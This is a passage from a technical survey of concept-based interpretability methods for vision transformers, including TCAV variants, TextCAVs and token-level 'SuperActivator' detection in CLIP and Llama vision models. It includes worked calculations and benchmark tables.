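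Fel and colleagues provide stronger evidence in favor of activation patterns in a transformer. They used DINOv2, a vision transformer pretrained without class labels, to separate landbirds from waterbirds. In their 2,066 training images, every waterbird appeared on water and every landbird on land, so a network could classify them all by the background. To find the background direction, they showed 64 other birds on both backgrounds and averaged the differences between each bird's two [CLS] vectors.

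They then trained the network with penalties on its reliance on this direction. One penalty was the squared sensitivity, as in Right Reason ClArC. The lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird and background was 51.6% with ordinary training and between 93% and 97.7% with the penalties. The difference of averages worked better than the classifier probes they tried, and accuracy improved steadily as they moved from a filter towards a pattern.

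Paired images help a lot here because each pair shows the same bird, so its species, pose and colour largely cancel out of the difference. An auditor with ordinary photographs of lakes and forests wouldn't have this advantage. The researchers also recalculated the direction every 100 training steps, because training could otherwise shift the background information to a new direction that the penalty didn't cover.

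### When a classifier is the better choice

A filter is better for detecting whether an image contains a concept. Pahde and colleagues give the example of a post-hoc concept bottleneck model, which computes concept scores from an existing network's activations. It needs accurate scores, but the vectors used to compute them don't have to align with the concept direction.

*Probing the Probes* compared the two on 148 object concepts in a ResNet-50, with 50 images in each set:

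| | Filter | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.829 | 0.804 |
| Accuracy with random backgrounds | 0.551 | 0.535 |
| Share of positive evidence inside the object's mask | 0.161 | 0.143 |
| Average cosine similarity between different concepts | 0.086 | 0.206 |

The filter scored slightly higher than the pattern on all four, but neither did well. With random backgrounds, both were close to the 50% expected from guessing. Filters improved with more training images, while patterns did not. If 99 of 100 horse photographs show grass, the one horse on a beach barely changes the average, but training can shift a classifier's boundary to include it.

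A filter can also be accurate without detecting the right thing. The researchers collected images that a first probe had wrongly classified as containing the concept, then used them as the "concept" set for a second probe. The second probe was trained without any images of the concept but still detected it with 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for the first. An analyst can therefore use a filter's accuracy to check that a layer holds information related to the concept, then use a pattern to calculate the sensitivity. Both steps still require images that show the concept against different backgrounds.

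### Concept vectors from text

Collecting example images of a concept is expensive, especially when only a doctor can label them. *TextCAVs* (Nicolson, Gal and Noble, 2024) replaces them with a written description, using CLIP, which turns images and text into vectors in a shared space.

The network under study has its own activation space, so they train two linear maps. The map h turns a CLIP vector into an activation of the network, and g does the reverse. For an image with CLIP vector u and activation a, the first part of the loss is

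‖h(u) − a‖² + ‖g(a) − u‖²

This part works only for images, because the network can't process text. The second part requires that applying both maps to a vector gives back the same vector. For a text vector s, the term is ‖g(h(s)) − s‖, and the terms for images are similar. The concept vector for a description is then v = h(s).

Nicolson and colleagues measure the activation just before the linear head, where the sensitivity is the same for every image, so they can calculate it without images. Training the maps requires images but not concept labels. Once the maps are trained, testing another concept requires only one line of text, so an analyst can try thousands.

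The earlier *Text2Concept* (Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues, 2023) uses a matrix G to map the network's activation a into CLIP's space. The dot product of Ga with a text vector s equals a · (Gᵀs), so Gᵀs acts as a filter that detects the concept. TextCAVs predicts activations from CLIP vectors, so its concept vector is closer to an activation pattern. However, the prediction h(s) estimates the whole activation of a picture that fits the description, not the change that the concept causes. Part of h(s) may be common to all descriptions, so the ranking of concepts is more informative than the sign of any one sensitivity. The ranking can also depend on the lengths of the vectors.

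On an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, the top concepts for "bullfrog" included "green frog", "boreal toad" and "snapping turtle". These are reasonable but reveal little about which visual features the network uses. A competition to find hidden triggers that the organisers had planted in ImageNet classifiers provided a better test. TextCAVs finished third, and its developers used it to identify all four secret triggers.

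They also planted a bias in a chest X-ray classifier by removing from its training data every patient who had atelectasis (a collapsed lung) but no support device, such as a tube or pacemaker. They then ranked 5,000 sentences from radiology reports by their sensitivity for atelectasis. Of the top 50 sentences, 44 referred to support devices, compared with 13 for a classifier trained on the unaltered data. The share about atelectasis fell from 56% to 4%.

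This is good evidence that TextCAVs can reveal a strong bias. But the normal classifier also had 13 sentences about devices, and an auditor usually has no unbiased copy for comparison. Nicolson and colleagues name three possible sources of irrelevant sentences: the network may use unexpected features, the map h may be inaccurate, or the gradient may be noisy. At the layer they used, the gradient is the fixed class weights, so the first two seem more likely. The text vectors could also add their own associations, since reports on collapsed lungs often mention tubes.

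The classifiers in both experiments were ResNet-50s, and the only vision transformer was the one inside CLIP. The same calculation would work for the final [CLS] vector of a vision transformer, but the map would have to be validated separately. An analyst could collect images for a few concepts and check whether h(s) points in a similar direction to the difference of averages. Ranking unrelated descriptions too would show how high a sentence can rank by chance. For a suspected shortcut, the most direct test is to edit the image, for example by removing the tube from an X-ray, and see whether the logit for atelectasis falls.

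## Concept sensitivity measured token by token in ViT-B/16

A concept vector for a vision transformer depends on which tokens supply the activations. At each layer of ViT-B/16, an analyst has four main options:

- The [CLS] vector has 768 numbers and leads most directly to the output. It is useless at the start of the network, where it is the same for every image, and it changes little in the first half.
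- A single patch token also has 768 numbers, but the analyst has to know where in the image to look.
- The mean of the patch tokens avoids that problem. However, the next layer takes the separate tokens as input, so the logit has no gradient with respect to the mean until the analyst decides how to spread a change over the 196 tokens.
- All the tokens together give 151,296 numbers, with a separate weight for every position. A few hundred example images can't determine that many weights reliably. The analyst can instead fit one vector of 768 numbers that all tokens share.

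### One method name, more than a hundred heatmaps

Papers often don't report choices like these. The best evidence concerns Grad-CAM, a heatmap method for convolutional networks. Grad-CAM weights each channel by the gradient of a class score, averaged over all positions in the channel. It then adds up the weighted channels and keeps the positive values. A vision transformer has no convolutional channels, so a researcher has to choose a substitute.

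*Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, the August 2026 audit, covers 175 papers that applied Grad-CAM or a closely related method to vision transformers. Only 26 justified the adaptation or explicitly built on work that did, and these used 13 distinct methods. Another 101 cited only methods designed for convolutional networks, 17 cited only a code library, and 13 cited nothing.

The audit lists six places in a transformer layer that could supply the activations. With twelve layers and two ways of weighting the gradient, that already makes 144 possible maps for one image and one class. For a photograph of a terrier, some maps highlighted the dog, others highlighted its surroundings, and a few looked almost inverted. Saying "we used Grad-CAM" is therefore not enough to identify the explanation, and a researcher could publish whichever map looks most convincing. The comparison doesn't show which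 map is right.

TCAV requires most of the same choices. In *ConEx* (2026), which fits CAVs to segments of images, the layer made a noticeable difference in ViT-B:

| Measure | Layer 1 | Layer 6 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion score (higher is better) | 34.86 | 35.38 | 32.40 |
| Deletion score (lower is better) | 11.03 | 10.39 | 11.89 |

The middle layer was best on both. In a ResNet, the insertion score varied only from 50.39 to 51.10. *ConEx* concludes that the choice of layer matters more in transformers, but it tested only the last three layers of the ResNet, while the transformer test ran from the first layer to the last. If early ResNet layers would have done worse, the comparison exaggerates the difference between the architectures.

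### Why the last patch tokens have no gradient

Let c be the [CLS] vector after the last layer of ViT-B/16, and let pᵢ be the vector for patch i. The logit for class k is

hₖ = wₖ · Norm(c) + bₖ

This formula does not include the patch tokens pᵢ, so their gradient is zero and every concept gets a misleading TCAV score of 0. Schnoor and colleagues avoid this by assigning the neutral value of 0.5 to any image with a zero gradient.

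Cheng (2025) describes the last-layer tokens other than [CLS] as untrained. More precisely, training gives no signal about what these output vectors should contain. The weights that produce them are still trained, because they also produce the [CLS] output.

The patch tokens do have gradients just before the last attention step. With a single attention head, that step changes the [CLS] vector to

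c + Σᵢ aᵢ V Norm(zᵢ)

where zᵢ is a token entering the layer, aᵢ is the attention that the [CLS] token pays to it, and the matrix V turns the token into its contribution. A change in zᵢ affects the [CLS] vector through this contribution and also by changing the attention weights. This is why pytorch-grad-cam's *Advanced Explainable AI for computer vision*, the guide to a widely used code library, lists the normalisation before the last attention step as a common choice for vision transformers.

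Another way around the zero gradient is to score the patch tokens without gradients. *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026) multiplies each normalised patch token from the last layer by the class weights, which gives a heatmap of wₖ · pᵢ. In a model that classifies from the [CLS] token, this heatmap shows how each patch token would score if it replaced the [CLS] vector, not what the patch contributed to the actual logit.

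*Rethinking Global Average Pooling* describes models that average their patch tokens before classifying. In these models, the logit is the average of wₖ · pᵢ over all patches, plus a constant, so the same heatmap shows how much each patch contributes to the actual logit. The gradient for each of the 196 tokens is wₖ/196 for every image, so a single CAV at that point can only have a TCAV score of 0 or 1.

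### What the final normalisation changes

The [CLS] vector has the same all-or-nothing problem if the analyst measures sensitivity after the final normalisation, because only the linear head follows. Measuring just before the normalisation makes the sensitivity depend on the image.

Normalisation subtracts the average of the vector's 768 entries and divides by their standard deviation σ. Call the result ĉ. The network then multiplies each entry by a learned number and adds another. Let u be the class weights wₖ after multiplying each entry by the corresponding learned number, and let ū be the average entry of u. Differentiating the logit along a concept vector v gives

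S = (1/σ) × [(u − ū) · v − (u · ĉ)(ĉ · v)/768]

The first term in the square brackets is the same for every image. The second depends on how closely the image's vector ĉ aligns with the class direction (u · ĉ) and the concept direction (ĉ · v).

Suppose the first term is 0.05 and u · ĉ is 10 for two photographs, but ĉ · v is 1 in the first and 5 in the second. The bracket is then 0.05 − 0.013, or about 0.037, for the first photograph and 0.05 − 0.065, or −0.015, for the second. The second photograph shows the concept more strongly, yet its sensitivity is negative because normalisation fixes the vector's length. A further step along v therefore also shrinks everything else in the vector, including other evidence for the class.

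The TCAV score at this point can therefore fall between 0 and 1 only for borderline concepts. If the first term were 0.5, ĉ · v would have to exceed 38 to reverse the sign, but it can't exceed √768, or about 27.7, when v has length 1. All images would still count as positive, and their sensitivities would differ only in size.

### How T-TCAV weights tokens by attention

Eggen and colleagues adapted TCAV to use all the tokens. In their method, T-TCAV, one concept vector can apply to all the tokens in a layer because every token at every layer of a transformer has the same number of entries.

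They fit a logistic regression to the tokens of the concept images and the negative images, then scale its weights to length 1 to get the CAV v. For each token i of a new image, they calculate the usual concept sensitivity and multiply it by the attention that the [CLS] token pays to that token:

Sᵢ = āᵢ × (∇ᵢhₖ · v)

Here ∇ᵢhₖ is the gradient of the logit with respect to token i, and āᵢ is the attention weight averaged over the layer's heads. The sensitivity for the whole image is the average over its N tokens:

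S(x) = (S₁ + S₂ + … + S_N) / N

The T-TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which S(x) is positive, as in the original method.

Suppose that an image has only three tokens:

| Token | Attention | Unweighted sensitivity | Weighted sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | −0.2 | −0.16 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Sum | 1.0 | 0.8 | −0.06 |

The sum is positive without attention weights and negative with them, so the image counts towards the score only when the weights are left out. Dividing the sums by three gives averages of 0.27 and −0.02, which have the same signs.

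Both results are correct, but they measure different changes. The unweighted sum is the rate at which the logit changes when all three tokens move along v by the same amount. The weighted sum is the rate when each token moves in proportion to its attention, so that the first moves eight times as far as each of the others. Adding stripes to a real photograph would change the tokens of the striped patches most, plus any tokens that had received information from them, so it would probably match neither case.

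Weighting by attention also partly repeats what the gradient already includes. Just before the last attention step, a patch token's contribution affects the [CLS] vector in proportion to its attention weight, so multiplying by attention again squares the weight for this part of the effect. A token with eight times as much attention as another could then count 64 times as much. The repetition is less exact in earlier layers, where information can also travel through other tokens, but the unweighted gradient still reflects attention.

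### Zebras, dog sleds and dalmatians

Eggen and colleagues tested T-TCAV on a ViT-B/16 with the ImageNet classes dalmatian, dog sled, fire engine and zebra. For each concept, they used 120 concept images and 120 negative images drawn at random from the other concepts. They repeated this with different negative images to get 50 relative CAVs per concept, and calculated the scores from 200 images per class at all twelve layers.

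In most cases, the concept expected to matter most had the highest score in the deeper layers. This suggests that the network relies more on the relevant concepts in layers closer to the output. However, the scores varied a lot between layers, which the researchers attribute to unstable CAVs.

A t-test at each layer compared the average score with 0.5, using a threshold of p < 0.05. If the twelve tests for a concept were independent, an unrelated concept would have a 46% chance of passing at least one. A consistent pattern over several layers is therefore better evidence than a single significant score.

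Two trends support the use of attention weights. In early layers, the [CLS] token spreads its attention almost evenly over the image, while concept sensitivity varies widely between tokens. In deeper layers, attention concentrates on a few tokens and concept sensitivity becomes more uniform. Eggen and colleagues suggest that self-attention has by then spread information about the concept to tokens whose patches don't show it. If so, attention would help identify which of these tokens matter to the output.

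An idealised calculation supports part of this account. *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing* (2026) considers a transformer with only attention and residual connections, in which the [CLS] vector keeps a fixed direction. If patch tokens keep taking in information from the [CLS] token, they all end up pointing in its direction, but this can take many layers. If each patch token gives the [CLS] token 10% of its attention, the largest relative difference shrinks by at least 5% per layer, so up to 54% of it could remain after twelve layers.

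The variance could also fall because gradients shrink near the output, where a patch token has fewer remaining layers through which to affect the [CLS] vector. Sensitivities that are all close to zero vary little, even if only some of the tokens contain information about stripes. Taking the dot product of each token with the CAV would test the researchers' explanation more directly, because concept sensitivity measures how the logit responds to a token, not how much of the concept the token contains.

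The token-level values also give concept maps. For "striped" in a zebra photograph, positive values covered more of the relevant regions in deeper layers, but also more of the surroundings. This is consistent with information spreading between tokens, but it makes the map less useful for locating the stripes.

### Huskies that seem to count against dog sleds

In a dog-sled photograph, the regions relevant to "Siberian husky" had mostly strong negative values at layer 9. Huskies also had relatively low T-TCAV scores for the dog-sled class. This is surprising because Kim and colleagues found huskies important for dog sleds in convolutional networks.

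Attention weights are never negative, so they can't be the source of the negative values. They can change the size of a token's contribution, but its sign comes from the token's gradient and the CAV. Eggen and colleagues suggest that the negative values may arise because the information the CAV represents is not enough for the classification, or because the CAV represents something that merely tends to appear in the husky images.

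A third explanation is that the CAV is relative, so its sensitivity can be negative even if huskies raise the dog-sled logit, as long as the competing concepts raise it more. How the CAV was fitted could matter too. Pahde and colleagues found that classifier weights, which logistic regression produces, can give wrongly negative sensitivities even for a part that defines the class. Refitting the CAV as a difference of averages, with random photographs as negatives, would test both possibilities. Removing the dogs from a photograph and measuring the change in the dog-sled logit would show whether the network uses them.

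At layer 6, the dotted regions of one dalmatian had positive values, while those of another had partly negative values. Both maps used the same class, concept and layer, so a fault in the CAV alone can't easily explain the difference. The gradient differs between images, and perhaps one image already had so much evidence for dots that adding more no longer helped. The example with the final normalisation shows how this can happen. Each map also has its own colour scale, so equally strong colours don't mean equally large effects.

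### What the probe learns from labelled images

The concept images are labeled as a whole, but T-TCAV fits its probe to individual tokens, so all 23,640 tokens from the 120 concept images count as examples of the concept. This is reasonable for a texture that fills the photograph. But if a husky covers 60 of the 196 patches, the other 136 also count as "husky", even though they may show snow or trees. Attention can move information about the dog into these tokens, so not all of their labels are wrong in the deeper layers, but most probably are in the early layers.

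Such labels let the probe learn the background along with the concept. Masks would help at early layers, where an analyst could keep only the tokens whose patches overlap the husky.

The [CLS] token supplies only one in 197 of the probe's examples, so the patch tokens almost entirely determine the CAV. But the [CLS] token can dominate the weighted score if its attention weight on itself is high. *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that the normalisation before attention brings the similarity between [CLS] and patch tokens close to zero. A direction that represents "striped" in a patch token may therefore represent something else in the [CLS] token. Fitting separate CAVs to the two kinds of token would show how often this matters.

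### Is attention evidence of use?

A token with a large attention weight can still have little effect on the [CLS] vector. *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features* (2025) tested this effect directly in models with register tokens, which are extra tokens that don't represent any patch. The study let the last attention step use only the patch tokens or only the registers, then compared the resulting [CLS] output with the original.

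In the two smaller models, the patch tokens alone gave almost the same output. In the largest, the registers gave a closer match than the patch tokens did. Attention to patches can therefore be a reasonable guide in one model and a poor one in another. ViT-B/16 is small by this standard, and the version Eggen and colleagues used has no registers, so the result is more a reason for caution about larger models than an objection to their experiment.

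Their own experiments on text suggest that attention contains some information about importance, but less than attention and gradients together. They ranked the words in short film reviews and measured how far the language model's output fell when they removed the highest-ranked ones. The average fall was 0.074 for a random ranking, 0.132 for attention from the [CLS] token, and 0.209 for that attention combined with gradients. SHAP, an established method that repeatedly hides parts of the input, reached 0.216. T-TCAV also combines attention with gradients, but they didn't run a comparable test on it.

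T-TCAV and ordinary TCAV gave different scores when compared on one concept per class. This shows that T-TCAV's weights affect the score, but it doesn't show whether they make it more accurate. Nobody knows how much this ViT-B/16 relies on stripes or huskies, so there was no correct score to compare with.

Eggen and colleagues acknowledge that neither score can be called the definitive ground truth, and that T-TCAV adds information about attention which an analyst may not need. They still consider T-TCAV the more complete picture for a transformer. They also argue against testing explanations by randomising the attention weights, because a network learns these weights together with its other parameters and the altered network would not match any trained one. This is a fair objection, but it doesn't apply to tests that edit the images or train a network on data with a known shortcut.

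### Visual-TCAV and the missing transformer test

*Visual-TCAV* includes a test with a known shortcut, though only for convolutional networks. The method takes the difference between the average activations of the concept images and random images, then averages it over positions to get one weight pᵢ per channel. Its concept map is

M = ReLU(p₁F₁ + p₂F₂ + … + pₘFₘ)

where Fᵢ is the map for channel i.

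The method uses integrated gradients to measure how much the concept contributes to a class. It starts with all activations at zero, raises them gradually to their actual values, and averages the gradient along the way. Multiplying each activation's average gradient by its actual value gives its contribution to the logit. Suppose a logit rises by the same amount as an activation until the activation reaches 1, then stays flat. At an activation of 3, the ordinary gradient is 0, so TCAV would find no sensitivity. The average gradient from 0 to 3 is 1/3, which gives a contribution of 3 × 1/3 = 1.

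The method then keeps only the positive contributions, rescales them, and adds up those that match the concept's channels and lie within its map. Unlike a TCAV score, the result shows how much a concept supports a class. However, it can't show that a concept counts against a class.

The researchers trained small convolutional networks on photographs of cucumbers, taxis and zebras, adding a coloured tag with the letter C, T or Z to between 0% and 100% of the training images. They tested each network on 200 images per class with the wrong tags. As in the original caption experiment, they used accuracy to judge whether the network relied more on the tag or the photographed object.

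The contributions mostly followed the accuracies. They also showed that the network trained with tags on every image gave almost no weight to the Z, because it classified any image without a C or a T as a zebra. The researchers had not planned this. TCAV gave high scores to both objects and tags in the networks trained with tags, even where accuracy had fallen. Part of that failure may come from the choice of layer. The researchers measured the contributions at the last convolutional layer. If they measured TCAV there too, with only averaging and a linear head after it, each CAV could score only 0 or 1.

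The other networks in the paper were ResNet50V2, Inception V3 and VGG16, all convolutional. *Visual-TCAV* leaves vision transformers to future work because their patch tokens can contain evidence from other parts of the image, which would make the concept maps less reliable. The tag experiment would work just as well with a ViT-B/16. A researcher could compare TCAV and T-TCAV with the accuracy on wrongly tagged images, and check whether the token-level values are highest at the tag.

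## Which tokens carry a concept in CLIP and Llama vision models

T-TCAV gives more weight to tokens that receive more attention, but attention doesn't show which tokens contain the concept. Goldberg and colleagues checked this more directly by taking the dot product of each token with the concept vector in CLIP ViT-L/14 and in Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct, a Meta model that answers questions about images. Most tokens inside a concept's region were hard to tell apart from tokens in images without the concept, but a few, which the researchers call SuperActivators, scored much higher.

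### Most tokens in the right place look ordinary

The concept score of a token z is its dot product with the concept vector v, s = v · z. The researchers used masks to find the tokens inside each concept's region and compared these tokens with tokens from images without the concept.

One useful cut-off is the 98th percentile of the comparison tokens' scores, which only 2% of them exceed. Many tokens inside the region scored below this cut-off, even in the deeper layers, so the concept vector did not separate the two groups well. A concept map that used this cut-off would miss much of the region.

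Maps can also highlight areas for concepts that are absent from the image. In a photograph of a dog reflected in a car mirror, the maps for "animal" and "person" highlighted the same area, although there was no person. Many of the tokens on the car scored low for "car".

In early layers, tokens inside the region score much like the comparison tokens. In deeper layers, a small share of the scores inside the region rise above those of the comparison tokens, while most stay in the same range.

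Goldberg and colleagues also point out that most images with a concept have at least one token above the 98th percentile, but many images without the concept could pass the same test by chance. CLIP ViT-L/14 cuts a 224 by 224 image into 256 patches, and if each had an independent 2% chance of exceeding the cut-off, 99% of images without the concept would have at least one such token. The real share is lower because neighbouring tokens are similar, but a detector that relies on a single token still needs a higher threshold.

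### How attention could produce extreme scores

The researchers' explanation starts with an idealised attention head that deals with only one concept. It reads the concept, so two tokens attend to each other more if both have high scores for it. It also writes the concept, so each token receives more of it from the tokens it attends to. In symbols, the matrices that produce queries and keys combine to γvvᵀ, and those that produce and write the values combine to λvvᵀ. The head then updates the concept score of token i as follows:

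sᵢ ← sᵢ + λ Σⱼ αᵢⱼ sⱼ, where αᵢⱼ = exp(γsᵢsⱼ) / Σₖ exp(γsᵢsₖ)

Here αᵢⱼ is the attention weight from token i to token j, γ sets how strongly the concept directs attention, and λ sets how much output the head adds back.

Suppose that γ and λ are both 0.5 and an image has eight tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and six zeros:

| Score before | Attention to the 2 | Attention to the 1 | Attention to the zeros | Average score received | Score after |
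|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.37 | 1.09 | 2.54 |
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 1.34 |
| 0 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.19 |

The gap between the top two scores grows from 1 to about 1.20, and the gap between the scores of 1 and 0 grows to about 1.15. The highest-scoring token gains most because it attends most to high-scoring tokens, including itself. Tokens that scored 0 also rise a little, so a background token can pick up some of the concept from elsewhere in the image.

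Goldberg and colleagues prove that in this idealised head every gap grows:

new gap = (1 + λγV) × old gap

V is the variance of the scores, weighted by attention and averaged over the interval between the two tokens. In the example, V is about 0.81 for the upper gap and 0.62 for the lower one.

The upper gaps grow faster when the scores are skewed so that most are low and a few are high. The slope of the update changes with s at a rate of λγ² times the third central moment of the attention-weighted scores, and this moment is positive when the long tail is on the high side. If the scores in the example were −2, −1 and six zeros, the lower gaps would grow faster instead.

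The head therefore amplifies an existing asymmetry but can't create one. The researchers observed a slight positive skew in the early layers and say that their theory doesn't explain where it comes from. Perhaps some patches, such as a dog's face, stand out more than patches of plain fur before attention has had much effect.

In a deep enough network, every token with a positive score eventually attends almost entirely to the highest-scoring one, and each layer then adds about the same amount to all their scores. With λ at 0.5, for example, scores of 2 and 1 become 3 and 2, then 4.5 and 3.5. The gap stays at 1, but the lower score rises from 50% of the higher one to 67% and then 78%. With many more layers, the ratio between the scores would approach 1. Goldberg and colleagues argue that real transformers are not deep enough for this, so the top scores still stand out at the last layer.

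### Evidence that trained models have such heads

A real layer has many heads, an MLP and more than one concept to process. The researchers therefore extended the proof to heads with limited interference. If the interference changes each attention logit (the value before the softmax) by at most Ξ, and each concept score by at most E, the new gap can differ from the formula by up to

½λ(e^(4Ξ) − 1) × (highest score − lowest score) + 2E

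This guarantee is weak. In the worked example, even with E at zero, a Ξ of only 0.1 allows an error of 0.25, which is more than the 0.20 by which the upper gap grew. This is a worst case, but it means the proof alone can't show that the gaps grow in a trained model.

The researchers assume on their website, DebugML, that every layer has at least one head that reads and writes the concept. To look for such heads, they fitted one concept direction just before attention and another just after it. They counted a head as aligned if the concept increased attention between tokens that both had it and the head wrote the concept back with a positive sign. Both effects also had to be unusually strong compared with those of 5,000 random directions, after correcting for the number of heads and tests.

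Every concept had at least one aligned head in every model, with a median of six and a maximum of nine. These numbers seem to count layers with an aligned head, not all aligned heads, because the test kept only the best head at each depth it covered (six depths in CLIP and nine for images in Llama). Aligned heads were most common in early and middle layers, where the scores also separate fastest. They were rarer near the end, so the assumption that every layer has one probably doesn't hold for every concept.

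The researchers then removed heads at one depth of each model, starting with the most aligned, and compared the effect with that of removing heads in 64 random orders. They measured the difference between the average of the top 5% of concept scores and the average of the middle 20%. On COCO, removal in order of alignment reduced this difference more than random removal did for all 29 concepts in Llama and for all but "appliance", "electronic" and "TV" in CLIP.

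This experiment supports the proposed mechanism because it changes the network instead of only describing it. But the researchers chose these heads because they write along the concept direction, and measured the scores along that direction right after the same layer, so some reduction was almost guaranteed. The experiment doesn't show that the effect accumulates over many layers or that it changes the model's final output.

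In a test that mainly checks the mathematics, they also built artificial heads and applied each one repeatedly to 200 tokens. The scores behaved as predicted, and adverse interference slowed or temporarily reversed their growth.

### [CLS], mean, last token or maximum

To decide whether an image contains a concept, an analyst has to turn hundreds of token scores into one. The main options are the [CLS] token's score, the average score of the patch tokens, the last token's score, and the highest score of any token. Goldberg and colleagues compared these options on the same images, choosing the layer and threshold separately for each concept and method. They also asked Llama whether the concept was present and counted "Yes" as a detection.

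The table gives the detection F1, averaged over concepts and weighted by how common they are. The concept vectors are the weights of linear classifiers:

| Model and dataset | Last token | [CLS] | Mean | Asking the model | Highest token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, COCO | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Llama, OpenSurfaces | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| Llama, Pascal | 0.46 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
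| CLIP, COCO | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.68 | – | 0.79 |
| CLIP, OpenSurfaces | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.52 | – | 0.56 |
| CLIP, Pascal | 0.49 | 0.75 | 0.70 | – | 0.82 |

The highest token scores best in every row. It also scored best with the three other types of concept vector tested on these datasets. On CLEVR-style images of a single rendered object, it scored 0.99 in CLIP and almost 1 in Llama. However, [CLS] did just as well in CLIP, so that test was too easy to separate the two tokens.

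The mean does badly when a concept covers little of the image. If a cup covers 5 of 256 patches, each with a score of 4, and the other patches average zero, the mean is only 0.08 while the maximum is 4. Using the last token is a habit from language models, where that token can summarise everything before it. In an image, it usually represents a patch in the bottom right corner. A token picked at random did better on COCO in Llama, with an F1 of 0.41.

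The mean and the maximum are the fairest to compare because they use the same concept vectors. The [CLS] token needs its own vector because its activations differ from those of the patches. *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers* gives an example in which one entry of the activation is large in patch tokens and almost zero in [CLS]. The best layer can also differ between [CLS] and patch tokens. *Artifacts and Attention Sinks* (2025) fitted probes for ImageNet classes to each layer of CLIP ViT-L/14. Probes on [CLS] did worse than probes on ordinary patch tokens in the middle layers and better in the final ones.

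The highest token's advantage depends on how well the alternatives are set up. For the mean on COCO in Llama, Goldberg and colleagues reported an F1 of 0.55 in an earlier version of their paper and 0.67 in the revised version. The highest token's F1 stayed at 0.83, so its lead fell from 0.28 to 0.16.

Comparing the concept vectors with asking the model is also somewhat unfair, because the vectors and their thresholds come from labelled COCO images, while the question uses only the concept's name. In COCO, "outdoor" is a group of objects that includes benches and traffic lights, so a model asked whether "outdoor" is present may well use a different meaning of the word.

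The researchers also tried using the average of the concept's tokens as the concept vector, instead of the classifier weights. Because they had already centred the activations on zero, this average points in the same direction as an activation pattern. With the highest-token rule, the classifier weights did better than the average in both models on all three sets of photographs. In Llama on COCO, the F1 was 0.83 for the weights and 0.75 for the average. This agrees with the earlier finding that classifier weights are better for detection, even where the pattern is better for measuring sensitivity.

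Taking the highest concept score across tokens can produce a false positive if a single token is an outlier. *Artifacts and Attention Sinks* describes tokens in CLIP that add noise to the patch representations, and these tokens could cause such errors. For text, *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) compared similar options and found that the maximum worked best for social and governance topics, while the last token worked best for environmental ones. That study took the maximum of each activation entry across tokens before applying a concept vector, so its method is related to taking the highest concept score but not identical.

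### Why the best threshold ignores most of the concept

Goldberg and colleagues then varied the threshold, setting it so that a chosen share δ of the tokens inside the concept's region would exceed it. They still counted a concept as present if any token exceeded it. For most concepts in Llama, F1 was highest when δ was between 5% and 10%, so the best threshold excluded at least 90% of the tokens inside the region.

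This works because one token is enough to detect the concept in an image. If each token had an independent 10% chance of passing the threshold, an object covering 20 patches would have an 88% chance of producing at least one SuperActivator. In practice, most images have no more than about one SuperActivator for every five tokens in the concept's region. Lowering the threshold finds more of the concept's tokens but also lets in more tokens from images without the concept, and any one of those causes a false positive.

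The researchers interpret the peak as evidence that only the extreme scores are reliable, but a similar peak would appear even without an unusual tail. If the comparison scores follow a normal distribution, and the scores inside the region follow the same distribution shifted up by 1.8 standard deviations, about 40% of the scores inside the region exceed the 98th percentile of the comparison scores. With 256 independent tokens per image, only about 6% of the tokens inside the region pass a threshold that limits false alarms to 10% of images. The low δ could therefore result largely from searching so many tokens. The plots of the scores, where the highest scores are clearly separated from the rest, are better evidence for a distinct tail.

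The best δ differs between concepts, and the researchers say this needs further analysis. Object size may be part of the reason. An object covering three patches would have a 27% chance of producing a SuperActivator at a δ of 10%, but an 88% chance at 50%.

The method also needs labelled validation images to set the threshold. Fixing δ at 10% for every concept removes the need to tune it and costs little:

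| Llama | Best alternative | δ fixed at 10% | Tuned threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| OpenSurfaces | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Pascal | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.82 |

An analyst still needs masks to find the highest-scoring 10% of tokens inside the region, whereas the tuned threshold needs only labels for whole images. Either may be hard to get for a rare medical sign.

### Finding the rest of the region

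A few high-scoring tokens can show that an image contains a dog without showing where the whole dog is. To find the whole region, Goldberg and colleagues averaged the SuperActivators in each image and used the average as the target instead of the concept vector. They applied nine attribution methods, including LIME and Grad-CAM, to find the parts of the image that make its tokens similar to the target. LIME hides random parts of the image many times and fits a simple model to the results.

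For Llama on COCO, the new target improved F1 against the masks for seven of the nine methods and made no difference for Grad-CAM and FullGrad. The average gain was about 0.03, and SHAP had the largest gain, 0.06. All of these images contained the concept and at least one SuperActivator, so the test leaves out images where detection failed.

The plain concept map, which simply shows each token's score for the original concept vector, was often a stronger competitor than these gains suggest:

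| Model and dataset | Plain concept map | LIME, concept vector | LIME, SuperActivators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, COCO | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Llama, Pascal | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Llama, OpenSurfaces | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| CLIP, COCO | 0.63 | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| CLIP, Pascal | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| CLIP, OpenSurfaces | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.50 |

On COCO, the plain map beat all nine attribution methods in both models, with either target. It did much worse on OpenSurfaces, where the concepts are materials such as wood and glass. Because the plain map also needs only one dot product per token, an analyst should try it first, but check it against some masks before trusting it.

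The plain map got worse on COCO when it used the average of the SuperActivators, with F1 falling from 0.65 to 0.50 in Llama. This may be because the average contains everything the chosen tokens have in common, such as the colour of a particular dog, and not only the concept.

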